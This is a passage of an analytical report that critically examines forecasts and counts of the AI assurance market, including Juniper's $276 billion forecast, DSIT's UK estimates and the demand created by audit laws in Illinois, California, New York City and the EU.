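If it grew at a steady 109% a year, the market would already be worth $14.5 billion in 2026, about five times Gartner's figure for securing AI. Juniper's definition is wider than Gartner's, and growth could come late in the period. But if the market were worth $3 billion in 2026, roughly the estimate in the TRiSM reports, it would have to triple every year to reach $276 billion by 2030.

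The forecast also looks too large next to the market for AI itself. ABI Research's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Market Analysis* (2024), published the same summer as the memo, predicted $391 billion in sales of all AI software by 2030. Assurance technology would equal 71% of that. S&P Global (2025) forecast $103 billion for generative AI software in 2029. On Juniper's growth path, companies would spend more than that on assurance in the same year, $132 billion.

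Those forecasts may turn out to be too low, because AI has advanced quickly since they were made. Juniper's definition also includes hardware security, so AI software is too small a base for comparison. S&P Global (2026) expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.2 trillion in 2030. Adding ABI's software forecast brings the total to about $1.6 trillion, and Juniper's $276 billion would be 17% of that. This is easier to believe than 71%, but still more than eight times Dell'Oro's ratio. At 2%, the same $1.6 trillion would support a market of $32 billion.

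Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit of a frontier developer might cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level of assurance, $1 million or more at the next level, and several million dollars a year at the top two. If ten developers each spent $5 million a year, the total would be $50 million. If auditing tools made up a fifth of Juniper's forecast, they would bring in $55 billion, enough for 55,000 audits at $1 million each, and nearly all of that money would have to come from ordinary businesses and governments.

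Juniper has a direct interest in forecasting a large market. It invests exclusively in AI assurance, according to DNV, an assurance company that put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund. Juniper launched its first fund in 2024, the year of the memo. Besides Apollo Research, its holdings include Goodfire and the red-teaming start-up Haize Labs, according to Extruct AI. A forecast of rapid growth helps such a firm attract investors and its start-ups raise money. But Juniper also loses money if it misjudges the market, so its interest is a reason to check the forecast rather than dismiss it.

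People who repeat the number often don't mention that it came from an investor, Juniper. The memo names Juniper in its later pages, but its opening summary attributes the forecast only to "new modelling", as does the institute's web page for Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways' work. Two years later, *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) attributed the forecast to "one independent market study".

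### From $276 billion to £18 billion

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, who work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted the British government to support the industry. Their top-down estimate of British revenue in 2030, almost $24 billion, comes to £18 billion. (An official projection of £18.8 billion is a separate figure.) The estimate has three premises:

1. The world market will reach $276 billion in 2030.
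2. Britain had 8.5% of the world cybersecurity market in 2022.
3. Britain will win the same share of AI assurance technology.

The estimate depends most on the size of the world market. With Dell'Oro's $8 billion in place of Juniper's forecast, the same calculation gives $680 million, or about £520 million at the memo's exchange rate. Dell'Oro's category is much narrower, so the two results are not directly comparable. But security and testing products would bring in far less than £18 billion.

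The 8.5% is Statista's figure for the revenue of Britain's cybersecurity sector divided by its figure for the world market. This share is meaningful only if both figures use the same definition of cybersecurity. If the world figure covered only purchases from outside suppliers, adding companies' spending on their own security staff, which McKinsey puts at 35% of budgets, would cut Britain's share to 5.5% and the final estimate to about £12 billion. A mistake about Britain's share would matter, but far less than a mistake about the world market.

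It is harder to judge whether Britain would keep its cybersecurity share in a new industry. The memo suggests that the share could be much higher than 8.5%, citing the country's researchers, its AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and start-ups such as Mindgard and Holistic AI. But the companies that would buy chip security or alignment tools are mostly American, and American companies often buy successful start-ups. When Red Hat bought Chatterbox Labs, for example, the London firm's sales became part of an American company's revenue.

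The same calculation for 2024, a year with British data, gives a British market of about £220 million, which is 8.5% of the $3.3 billion world market implied by Juniper's growth path. But the government's 2024 study put the gross value added of British AI assurance firms at £1.01 billion, and their revenue must have been higher. Either Britain's share was several times larger than 8.5%, or the government and Juniper were counting different things. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, because the government included consulting and training. If so, the £18 billion is not comparable with official figures for British AI assurance.

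The memo's recommendations do not depend on the £18 billion figure. Its main spending requests were £10 million in grants for early research and £50 million in prizes and similar rewards. That £60 million total is only 0.3% of £18 billion, but it would be about 12% of annual revenue of £520 million. A government might still accept spending that larger share for the sake of safer AI.

### How far the cybersecurity analogy goes

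It is reasonable to compare AI assurance with cybersecurity because both industries sell protection against failures in a technology that businesses adopt before they fully understand its risks. The British government's DSIT also makes the comparison, pointing out that the country's mature cybersecurity assurance industry is worth nearly £4 billion to the economy.

Companies also pay outsiders for this kind of help in cybersecurity. McKinsey found that total cybersecurity spending rose from $140 billion in 2020 to $200 billion in 2024, with a growing share going to outside suppliers. It expected NIS 2, a European cybersecurity law, to raise affected companies' security budgets by up to 22% in the law's first years.

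More than 97% of the customers in McKinsey's survey expected to pay outside vendors more to secure AI, and 52% expected this to raise their vendor costs by more than 5%. If that 52% accounted for a proportionate share of the $130 billion that goes to outside suppliers, the increase would be at least $3.4 billion a year. This is 13 times McKinsey's own forecast for securing AI in 2027, and closer to Gartner's forecast. However, customers may not spend as much as they plan to, and some of the money might go on upgrades to existing products.

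None of this supports a market of $276 billion. That is more than all organisations spent on cybersecurity in 2024, including the wages of their own staff. McKinsey expected outside suppliers' cybersecurity sales to grow by 12.4% a year until 2027. If that growth continued until 2030, their sales would reach about $260 billion. To reach $276 billion, AI assurance would have to grow from a $1.6 billion market to one larger than the whole cybersecurity industry within seven years.

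The two industries also differ in who suffers when something goes wrong. A company that neglects cybersecurity is likely to bear the losses itself, and McKinsey puts the average cost of a successful breach at $5 million. When an AI system fails, the victim is often someone else. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit of a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children to predict which ones were at risk. The audit found that the system mainly detected poverty, but nobody ever published the report. The errors harmed the children's families, who were not the ones deciding whether to buy an audit.

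Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over ten years. They blame a lack of funding and the absence of any requirement to test. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and would benefit if funders required more of them. Demand is weak in richer markets too. Wahl (2026) writes in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* that it remains "well below where it needs to be". Wahl's employer, Armilla, sells AI assurance.

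DSIT's £4 billion figure is a better guide than a figure for the whole cybersecurity industry, because it covers assurance and excludes products such as firewalls and password managers. If it measures gross value added, and the industry generates 60p of value added per £1 of revenue, as is typical of large British AI companies, the industry's revenue is about £6.7 billion. British AI assurance firms would need well over twice that revenue to reach £18 billion by 2030.

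## The United Kingdom's count of AI assurance firms

The British government has published the most transparent bottom-up estimate of a market for AI assurance. In its 2024 study, DSIT estimated that 524 firms supply AI assurance in the United Kingdom, employ 12,572 people and generate £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA). DSIT gives the number of firms of each type, says which organisations it left out and names the consultancy that did the work, details that publishers of syndicated reports rarely offer for free.

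The consultancy was Frontier Economics. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement website, lists a £159,725 contract with Frontier that ran from November 2023 to March 2024 and was apparently for this study. The figures therefore describe the market in 2023 or very early 2024, although later government documents date them to 2024.

DSIT's main report does not explain how Frontier found the firms or separated their assurance work from their other work. Frontier's economic assessment is a separate annex. The published results can still be compared with one another and with the government's studies of the whole AI sector.

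### Who the 524 firms are

DSIT divides the suppliers into four types but describes only the specialised firms in detail, so the examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Type | Firms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 | A start-up that audits banks' chatbots |
| AI developers | 225 | A company that builds chatbots and offers tests of them |
| Diversified firms | 182 | A consultancy that advises on AI risk among many other subjects |
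| In-house adopters | 33 | A bank that checks its own chatbot |

The specialised companies generate £0.36 billion of the GVA, and the other three types generate the remaining £0.65 billion. DSIT excluded non-profits, universities and research institutes because they do not provide commercial services. The reason for including in-house adopters is less clear. They may sell some assurance to others, or Frontier may have valued their internal work.

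Dividing the £1.01 billion by the number of employees gives about £80,000 of GVA per person. This is plausible, since the British AI sector as a whole generated about £74,000 per person in 2022 and £90,000 in 2023. However, the result would also be plausible if Frontier had calculated GVA by multiplying its staff estimate by a typical value per worker, and the GVA figure would then be only as reliable as the staff count.

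The assurance staff count looks high. AI companies employed about 50,000 people in AI-related jobs in 2022, and DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023* reported an increase of 14,500 the following year. The assurance count is equivalent to almost a fifth of the resulting total. Most assurance staff should appear in both counts, because specialised firms and AI developers employ 96% of them.

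The other 4%, about 500 people, work for the 215 diversified firms and in-house adopters, an average of just over two each. That is surprisingly few if the diversified firms include the large accountancy firms and consultancies that advertise AI assurance.

If every worker generates £80,000, the specialised companies employ about 4,500 people and the developers about 7,600, an average of 34 at each developer. That average seems high, because 60% of the AI companies in the UK government's March 2023 study of the sector had fewer than ten employees in total. Either Frontier's 225 developers are unusually large, or many of the people it counted spend only part of their time on assurance.

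Some evidence supports the first explanation. DSIT classifies only 60% of assurance suppliers as small or medium-sized, compared with 96% of AI companies in the March 2023 study. In the related field of data assurance, 87% of firms have fewer than 50 employees, according to ODI's *Data assurance market*. But if the other 40% of the 524 AI assurance suppliers are large, that makes about 210, more than the 132 large AI companies of any kind found in the March 2023 study.

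Specialised and diversified firms together generate at most about £400 million of this total, again assuming £80,000 per worker, although the total is often taken as the size of an industry of independent checkers. The other £600 million or so comes from AI developers. DSIT does not say how much of that they earn by selling assurance to customers and how much reflects checks on their own products. The UK government acknowledges in its 2025 roadmap that third-party firms are a "relatively small portion" of the market.

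The headline figures also look more precise than they are. DSIT reports employment as an exact number of people but can say only that between 47% and 69% of suppliers are in London. It also says the British market is larger, relative to the economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France, but the main report doesn't give those countries' totals.

### How the count depends on the definition

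Other government documents give very different numbers of firms. The narrowest count comes from Perspective Economics' *AI and Software Cyber Security Market Analysis*, which DSIT commissioned in November 2024. It counts firms active in the United Kingdom that protect AI systems from attack. The consultancy searched company databases and websites, shortlisted 303 firms, and used software to separate those that secure AI from those that use AI in ordinary security products. It found 66 firms that secure AI, only 14 of which did nothing else.

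| Firms | Source | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Perspective Economics | Firms that specialise in securing AI |
| 17 | UK government, March 2023 | "Dedicated" AI assurance companies |
| 66 | Perspective Economics | All firms that secure AI, including general cybersecurity firms |
| 84 | DSIT, 2024 | Specialised AI assurance companies |
| 161 | UK government, 2025 | "UK-based assurance firms" |
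| 524 | DSIT, 2024 | All commercial suppliers of AI assurance |

The roadmap attributes its figure of 161 firms to DSIT's 2024 analysis, but the main report of that analysis does not contain the figure, and no combination of its four types of firm adds up to 161. The figure might be the 84 specialised companies plus the diversified firms headquartered in Britain, but the roadmap does not define it. The roadmap also says that "over 524 companies" operate in the market.

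DSIT presents the increase from 17 specialised companies to 84 as evidence that the market "has grown significantly in the space of 2 years". The two numbers come from different studies with different aims. The March 2023 study, which Perspective Economics helped produce, was designed to measure the whole AI sector, and the 17 assurance companies appear in a box about policy.

Their method would have missed many assurance firms. DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study methodological annex* reports that they started with 3,421 possible AI companies and filtered the list with 217 key words and categories. To count as "dedicated", a company had to earn most of its money from its own AI technology. An auditing firm that examined other companies' chatbots but sold no AI of its own could fail that test. The researchers also assigned each company a single main capability, so a firm that mainly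 sold software but also tested for bias might have gone into a category other than assurance.

Frontier apparently searched more widely. Perspective Economics says the count of 84 is based on "broad terms" such as AI governance and responsible AI. Many consultancies could describe their work in those terms without testing a model.

Other growth rates give a rough idea of how much of the increase could be real. The table applies each rate forwards from the 17 companies and backwards from the 84.

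| Growth assumed between the studies | 17 companies would become | 84 companies would have been |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (all AI companies, 2022 to 2023) | 20 | 72 |
| 40% (two years at the rate in DSIT's projection for assurance) | 24 | 60 |
| 85% (all AI companies, 2022 to 2024) | 31 | 45 |

Even at the fastest of these growth rates, a study using Frontier's definition in 2022 would have found about 45 companies, nearly three times the number in the March 2023 study. The difference in method therefore probably explains more of the increase than growth does.

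The revenue figures also suggest that Frontier included bigger, more established businesses that the earlier researchers had put elsewhere or left out. The 17 companies had total revenue of just over £34 million, or about £2 million each. The 84 companies have GVA of £360 million, or £4.3 million each. If they generate 60p of GVA for every £1 of revenue, as large British AI companies do, their revenue is about £600 million, nearly 18 times the earlier total. New companies are usually small, so a wave of start-ups should have lowered average revenue per company.

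Assurance may have grown faster than the rest of the AI sector. Businesses took up chatbots quickly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which probably made more of them worry about an AI system's replies to their customers, and the European Union was finishing its AI Act. But 67 new assurance companies would equal a quarter of all the AI companies that register in Britain in an average year, and only 11 of the original 17 had started since 2017.

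### Possible demand

DSIT estimates that customers could spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion a year more on AI assurance than suppliers currently take in. It measures this gap in turnover rather than GVA, but the main report does not give suppliers' current turnover. If suppliers generated 60p of GVA per £1 of turnover, their turnover would be about £1.7 billion. At the 41p generated by the AI sector as a whole in 2023, it would be £2.5 billion.

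The lower turnover figure implies possible demand of between £2.8 billion and £6.7 billion, of which customers would already be buying between a quarter and three-fifths. If all possible demand became real, the market would grow by about two-thirds at the low end of the range and quadruple at the high end, a difference that matters for policy.

Many companies don't know what assurance is or why they might need it, so the gap does not consist of customers waiting to be served. Only 44% of the business leaders in DSIT's survey felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems comply with existing British rules. DSIT also thinks buyers concerned mainly about their reputations may overlook other risks that assurance could reduce.

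Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* lists four reasons why the market is smaller than it could be. The bank with a website chatbot can illustrate each one.

- **Information asymmetries:** the bank cannot easily tell a good tester from a bad one, and the tester may not get enough information about the model to do the job well.
- **Positive externalities:** a careful test also benefits the bank's customers and may increase trust in other banks' chatbots, but the bank pays the whole cost.
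- **Uncertainty about the AI market:** the bank may postpone a test because the rules, or the chatbot itself, could soon change.
- **Coordination failure:** a shared standard would help every bank and tester, but each may wait for the others to adopt one first.

These are standard economic reasons why people buy too little of something useful. They support the claim that more assurance would be worthwhile, but they don't establish whether the missing spending is closer to £1 billion or £5 billion.

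Some of the extra money might go to AI developers rather than independent firms, since developers are the largest group of suppliers and know their own systems best. But members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive. If businesses share that view, some of the independent firms' growth could come from customers switching away from developers, with little change in total spending.

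### Two projections for 2035

DSIT's 2024 study projects that GVA from AI assurance could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. The roadmap, published less than a year later, puts the potential at "over £18.8 billion". Both start from £1.01 billion in 2024, so the annual growth rates over 11 years are:

(6.53 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 = 18.5%

(18.8 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 = 30.5%

If the starting value really belongs to 2023, the rates fall to 16.8% and 27.6%.

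For the lower projection, Frontier assumed that the market would keep growing until 2035 at about the same rate as in the previous five years. Five years is a short record for such a young industry, and small differences in the growth rate matter over 11 years. The market would reach £2.9 billion at 10% a year and £11.8 billion at 25%.

DSIT describes the £6.53 billion in two ways. In the body of the study, it says the market could reach that figure "even if many current market barriers continue to exist". In the executive summary, it says the market could exceed the figure "if opportunities to drive future growth are realised", and in the foreword the minister also makes growth beyond it conditional on action. These statements are compatible if £6.53 billion is the outcome without new policies and any further growth depends on them. But a reader who sees only the summary could easily attribute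 the entire sum to the government's plans.

The UK government's press release, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, makes that reading more likely. It says the market is "set to grow six-fold" and that this growth will unlock more than £6.5 billion. But the increase over today's market would be £5.5 billion a year, and on Frontier's assumptions most or all of it would happen anyway.

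The roadmap gives no source for the £18.8 billion, though it has footnotes for several other claims. It also does not mention the £6.53 billion or explain why the potential has nearly tripled. The £18.8 billion may come from a more optimistic scenario of Frontier's. Frontier's summary refers to a "higher growth rate" that new policies could bring about, but gives no number for it. The roadmap's figure also depends on a different condition, the removal of barriers to the adoption of AI in general.

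The £18.8 billion projection is the same as the March 2023 study's figure for private investment in British AI companies since 2016. There is no evidence that anyone copied one number from the other. The projection is also easy to confuse with an estimate of £18 billion in revenue in 2030, published by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank.

The projection's meaning has changed as people repeat it. On the day the roadmap appeared, the minister responsible, Clark (2025), told Parliament that the market could be worth "as much as £18.8 billion". The roadmap, which has a foreword by the same minister, says the market could exceed that amount.

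Growth of 30.5% is plausible for a year or two. GVA in the British AI sector rose by 57% in 2023 and 103% in 2024. Sustaining it for 11 years would be much harder. The higher projection for assurance, £18.8 billion, is about 60% more than the whole AI sector generated in 2024, according to the UK government. To reach it, AI would have to become a far larger part of the economy. DSIT cites a forecast that the British AI market will exceed $1 trillion by 2035, and if that is right, the higher projection would be only about 2.5% of the market.

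### Why demand in defence does not always produce sales

Defence and security organisations have strong reasons to check their AI systems, because a mistake can kill people or send an innocent person to prison. Karner and colleagues held 15 interviews with officials and suppliers between August and October 2025 to find out why these organisations do not buy more assurance. Fifteen interviews can't show how common each problem is or how much money is at stake, but they explain why organisations that need testing may not buy it.

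Some organisations, including the intelligence agencies, do most of the work themselves, and one interviewee described existing internal processes as "free resources". GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has given away one of its tools, which stores models and records describing them. The armed forces have less expertise in AI, and several interviewees called outside suppliers "critical" for them.

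Willing buyers face practical obstacles. Suppliers may need security clearance, and police forces often return to the few companies that have already passed the checks. Much of the money for autonomous systems in defence will not arrive until 2027. One official complained that the government's process for buying tanks would be far too slow for buying models. Some buyers also assume that any system they purchase has already been through assurance.

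Suppliers often cannot see the training data or learn how a client will use a system. Short pilot contracts with no promise of further work give them little reason to build specialised tests, especially if they are start-ups that cannot afford a loss. Interviewees also said that many suppliers concentrate on frontier AI, while defence needs checks on a much wider range of systems. Without recognised certificates, good suppliers struggle to prove their quality, and buyers adapt their own procedures instead.

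The testing procedure affects the size of the market. One official wanted the government to set the standards, contractors to test systems against them, and the government to confirm the results with its own staff or an outside firm. Each system could then produce one paid assessment, or two if an outside firm confirmed the results.

Secrecy makes these problems worse in defence than in most industries. But they probably reduce sales elsewhere too, because DSIT's study also describes confusion about what assurance means and a lack of certification, and the 2025 roadmap reports a skills shortage.

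### Plans for a profession, but no new count

The government has since concentrated on the quality of assurance. The roadmap promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a consortium to prepare for a recognised assurance profession. The consortium started work in June 2026 under BCS, the professional body for computing, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) by the technology trade association techUK. In its first year, it is supposed to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills different assurance jobs require and list the information suppliers need from clients.

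techUK, which leads the consortium's industry advisory group, gave no new estimate of the market. It repeated the figure of just over £1 billion for 2024 and raised the projection slightly, to "nearly £19 billion". The £1 billion estimate is now almost three years old, and the GVA of the British AI sector doubled in 2024 alone.

The consortium's work could eventually make the market easier to measure. Its members hope to create a professional certificate, probably beginning with AI auditors. A register of certified auditors would give researchers a list to start from, so they would no longer have to infer from a company's website whether it tests AI systems or only gives advice.

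## How much demand audit laws could create

A law adds to the market for AI testing only if it makes companies pay outsiders for something they would not have bought anyway, and few current rules do that on a large scale. Forecasters still often expect regulation to turn possible demand into sales. The European think tank interface, for example, argues that EU rules on outside evaluation could help AI assurance grow, and repeats the $276 billion forecast as the market's expected size.

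| Rule | Who buys | What | From whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | A yearly compliance audit | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | From January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody has to | Optional audits | Verification organisations that the state designates | Designation rules due by January 2028 |
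| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | An external auditor's services | Undefined | Hired by December 31, 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers that signed it | Independent evaluations in certain situations | Qualified evaluators | Already applies |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers of some biometric systems and regulated products | A conformity assessment | An officially approved assessor | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
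| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using certain hiring software | A yearly bias audit | An independent auditor | Since July 2023 |

### Rules for the largest developers

Illinois has the strictest of these rules for frontier developers. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A bank that licenses a model for its chatbot has no duties under the act.

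The audit covers compliance, so it may involve little testing. A developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and how good its internal controls are. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but the act does not require them to run a particular number of tests. An auditor could probably do much of the work by reading documents and interviewing staff.

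An accountancy firm could therefore compete with specialist testers for these contracts. The act requires auditors to have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety, which a large firm could gain by hiring a few specialists. Developers may pay their auditors, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, but they don't have to. If a non-profit did the audit for free, the developer would meet its obligation without buying anything.

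California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, does not require any company to undergo an audit, according to the final text published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law requires a state agency to write the criteria and application process for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 2028, but companies do not have to hire one. A press release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for third-party assessments.

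SB 813 may still encourage some companies to buy audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. A cautious company might pay for one for legal protection, much as some clients of security firms pay for a report to show their customers.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts the audits it covers must join a state register and pay a yearly fee, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Licensed accountants are exempt from some of its requirements. The register should help researchers count firms, but the fees and rules will raise auditors' costs without guaranteeing them customers.

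The White House accord has the earliest deadline. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. By the same date, the companies must also form internal teams to monitor model safety, which could direct more money into in-house testing than into outside audits. Hiring an auditor may not require paying one, since the programme that OpenAI presents as meeting its commitments includes Transluce, which charges no fee.

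In Europe, the AI Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind a bank's chatbot. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, the code sets out when a model needs an independent assessment. AVERI notes in MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* that signatories must also give qualified evaluators enough access, information and time. The likely customers for these assessments are mostly the same few companies that Illinois will regulate.

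That overlap limits how much demand new rules can add. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the similar laws of California, New York and Illinois already amount to a national standard in practice. If another state copied Illinois's audit requirement, developers would probably reuse one report for both. The Illinois act lets a developer comply by following a designated federal law with equivalent audits. California's agency must also try to accept work done for similar requirements elsewhere.

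### What audits of frontier developers would be worth

The value of these audits depends mainly on how many developers need one and what each would pay. Six companies signed the accord, and a few others, such as Amazon and Microsoft, may also train models large enough to fall under the Illinois act, so ten developers is a reasonable guess. Illinois should know the number in 2027, when covered developers must start filing disclosure statements. The fixed computing threshold will cover more companies as training becomes cheaper, but the revenue threshold will still exclude most start-ups.

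Nobody has yet sold an audit under the Illinois act, so the price is even less certain. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a limited audit would cost $300,000 and continuous checks several million dollars a year. METR's investigation used $400,000 of computing, but that was only part of its cost, and the investigation was a different kind of job. The table is the author's own calculation, not a published forecast.

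| Assumption | Developers | Price per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited audits of the accord's signatories | 6 | $300,000 | $1.8 million |
| Deeper audits | 10 | $1 million | $10 million |
| Continuous audits | 10 | $5 million | $50 million |
| Upper limit | 10 | $20 million | $200 million |

The second row is probably closest to what Illinois requires, and even that may be too high for a compliance audit. The $20 million price is well above any estimate for a single audit, but it allows for large teams and heavy computing use.

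Even the upper limit is only about 3% of the $6.17 billion that The Business Research Company expects AI red-teaming services to earn in 2030. Ten developers would have to spend $617 million each to reach that total. An audit of this kind could matter a great deal for safety and for the finances of a small evaluator, but it can't account for a market of several billion dollars.

### New York City's test of a mandate

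A law that covers ordinary businesses could reach far more customers. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must pay for an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit mostly compares success rates between groups. If a tool selects 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate divided by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.6. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratios but sets no minimum.

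*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early check of whether employers obeyed the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The employers came mainly from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample over-represented professional jobs.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to applicants |
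|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but the rest were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two employers could use the same software and reach different conclusions because one gives its scores more weight. The study's term for this is "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

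Researchers also contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. An audit law can therefore reduce demand for audits if companies find it cheaper to avoid the regulated tools than to audit them.

Some employers posted the same report as their software supplier, so the 18 employers had only 13 different reports. Multiplying the number of employers by the price of an audit would therefore overestimate sales. But counting published reports could underestimate them, because several auditors said that clients had paid for audits and then kept the results private.

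Those clients had a reason to do so, since a bad result could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case, and lawyers may advise that ignoring the publication rule is safer. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which looks suspiciously good. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below 0.8.

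More audits appeared later, but not many. By early November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applications, but not all such software falls under the law. The city keeps no central collection of reports, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours searching and probably missed some.

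Audit prices allow an estimate of auditors' revenue from the published audits. *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026) advertises a price of $1,950 for auditing one tool. SHRM's *AI Bias Audits Are Coming* quotes the hiring-software company PandoLogic, which said an audit could cost $20,000 to $75,000. If each of the 44 reports cost $1,950, auditors earned about $86,000 over 16 months. If each of the 116 audits cost $75,000, they earned $8.7 million. Even with nine unpublished audits for every published one, the higher total would be only $87 million.

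Weak enforcement did not help audit sales. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". City officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

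The city also relied on complaints to decide where to look, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. An employer that posted nothing therefore ran little risk of a fine, even though penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers on such rules, expects more investigations and higher penalties, which could bring auditors more work.

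### Which rules could change the total

At prices as low as New York's, bringing in $1 billion would require about 513,000 audits at $1,950 each, or 13,300 at $75,000. Only a rule covering ordinary businesses across a whole country, or several countries, could plausibly create that much demand.

Suppose a national law required 100,000 companies to buy a yearly audit. That number is possible in a large country, since Capital Economics estimated that 432,000 British companies had adopted AI by 2020. The table, again the author's own calculation, compares full compliance with a rate of 5%, the share of employers in the New York study that posted an audit. That share was not a true compliance rate, but it shows how much demand could depend on the law's wording and enforcement.

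| Share of companies that buy | Market at $1,950 per audit | Market at $20,000 per audit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $195 million | $2 billion |
| 5% | $9.8 million | $100 million |

The same law could create a market of anywhere from $10 million to $2 billion. A forecast that assumes every covered company buys an expensive audit would use the top right-hand figure, $2 billion. New York's experience so far is closer to the bottom row.

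The EU's duties for high-risk systems are the best candidate for a rule on this scale. They will cover AI that screens job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets a loan, along with AI in products such as medical devices. But most makers of software for hiring, education and lending can do the required checks themselves and declare their own compliance. The law requires outside assessors mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need them under other laws.

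Self-assessment may still lead to some sales. A bank without enough expertise might pay a consultant to prepare its documents or a security firm to test the tool. These purchases are voluntary, so their number is hard to predict from the text of the law. The EU has postponed the duties to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which delays much of the income that earlier forecasts may have included.

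Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that California's new laws would probably lead to more rules. She may be right about legislation, but the Illinois audits and California's auditor register don't begin until 2028 and 2029, so the voluntary accord is the only new measure likely to bring auditors much income in 2027.

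### Whether mandates create a sound market

Supporters of compulsory audits often compare them to financial audits. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argues that accountancy firms stake their reputations on every set of accounts they approve. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after signing off the books of Enron, the fraudulent energy company. The threat of ruin gives auditors a strong reason to be careful, but Arthur Andersen's collapse also shows that a large, established auditor can approve false accounts anyway.

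The stronger argument for mandates is that companies buy too few tests when other people bear the losses from a failure. *Null Compliance* is highly critical of New York's law but credits it with creating opportunities for auditors and making some information about hiring tools public.

Opponents say that lawmakers are creating a profession before anyone has agreed on standards for its work. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for this reason and warned that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of doubtful quality, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a legislative hearing. SB 813 partly answers this objection, because California must publish its criteria for verification organisations a year before auditors have to register. But the criteria could still be poor, and Illinois will require audits from the same month that California's criteria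 are due.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, sees value in outside assessment but is wary of badly designed mandates. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and notice risks that a company's own staff miss. But a law can require a test before anyone knows how to do it well, because, according to the paper, it is still very hard to design evaluations that measure what assessors want to know, and people disagree about which risks matter most.

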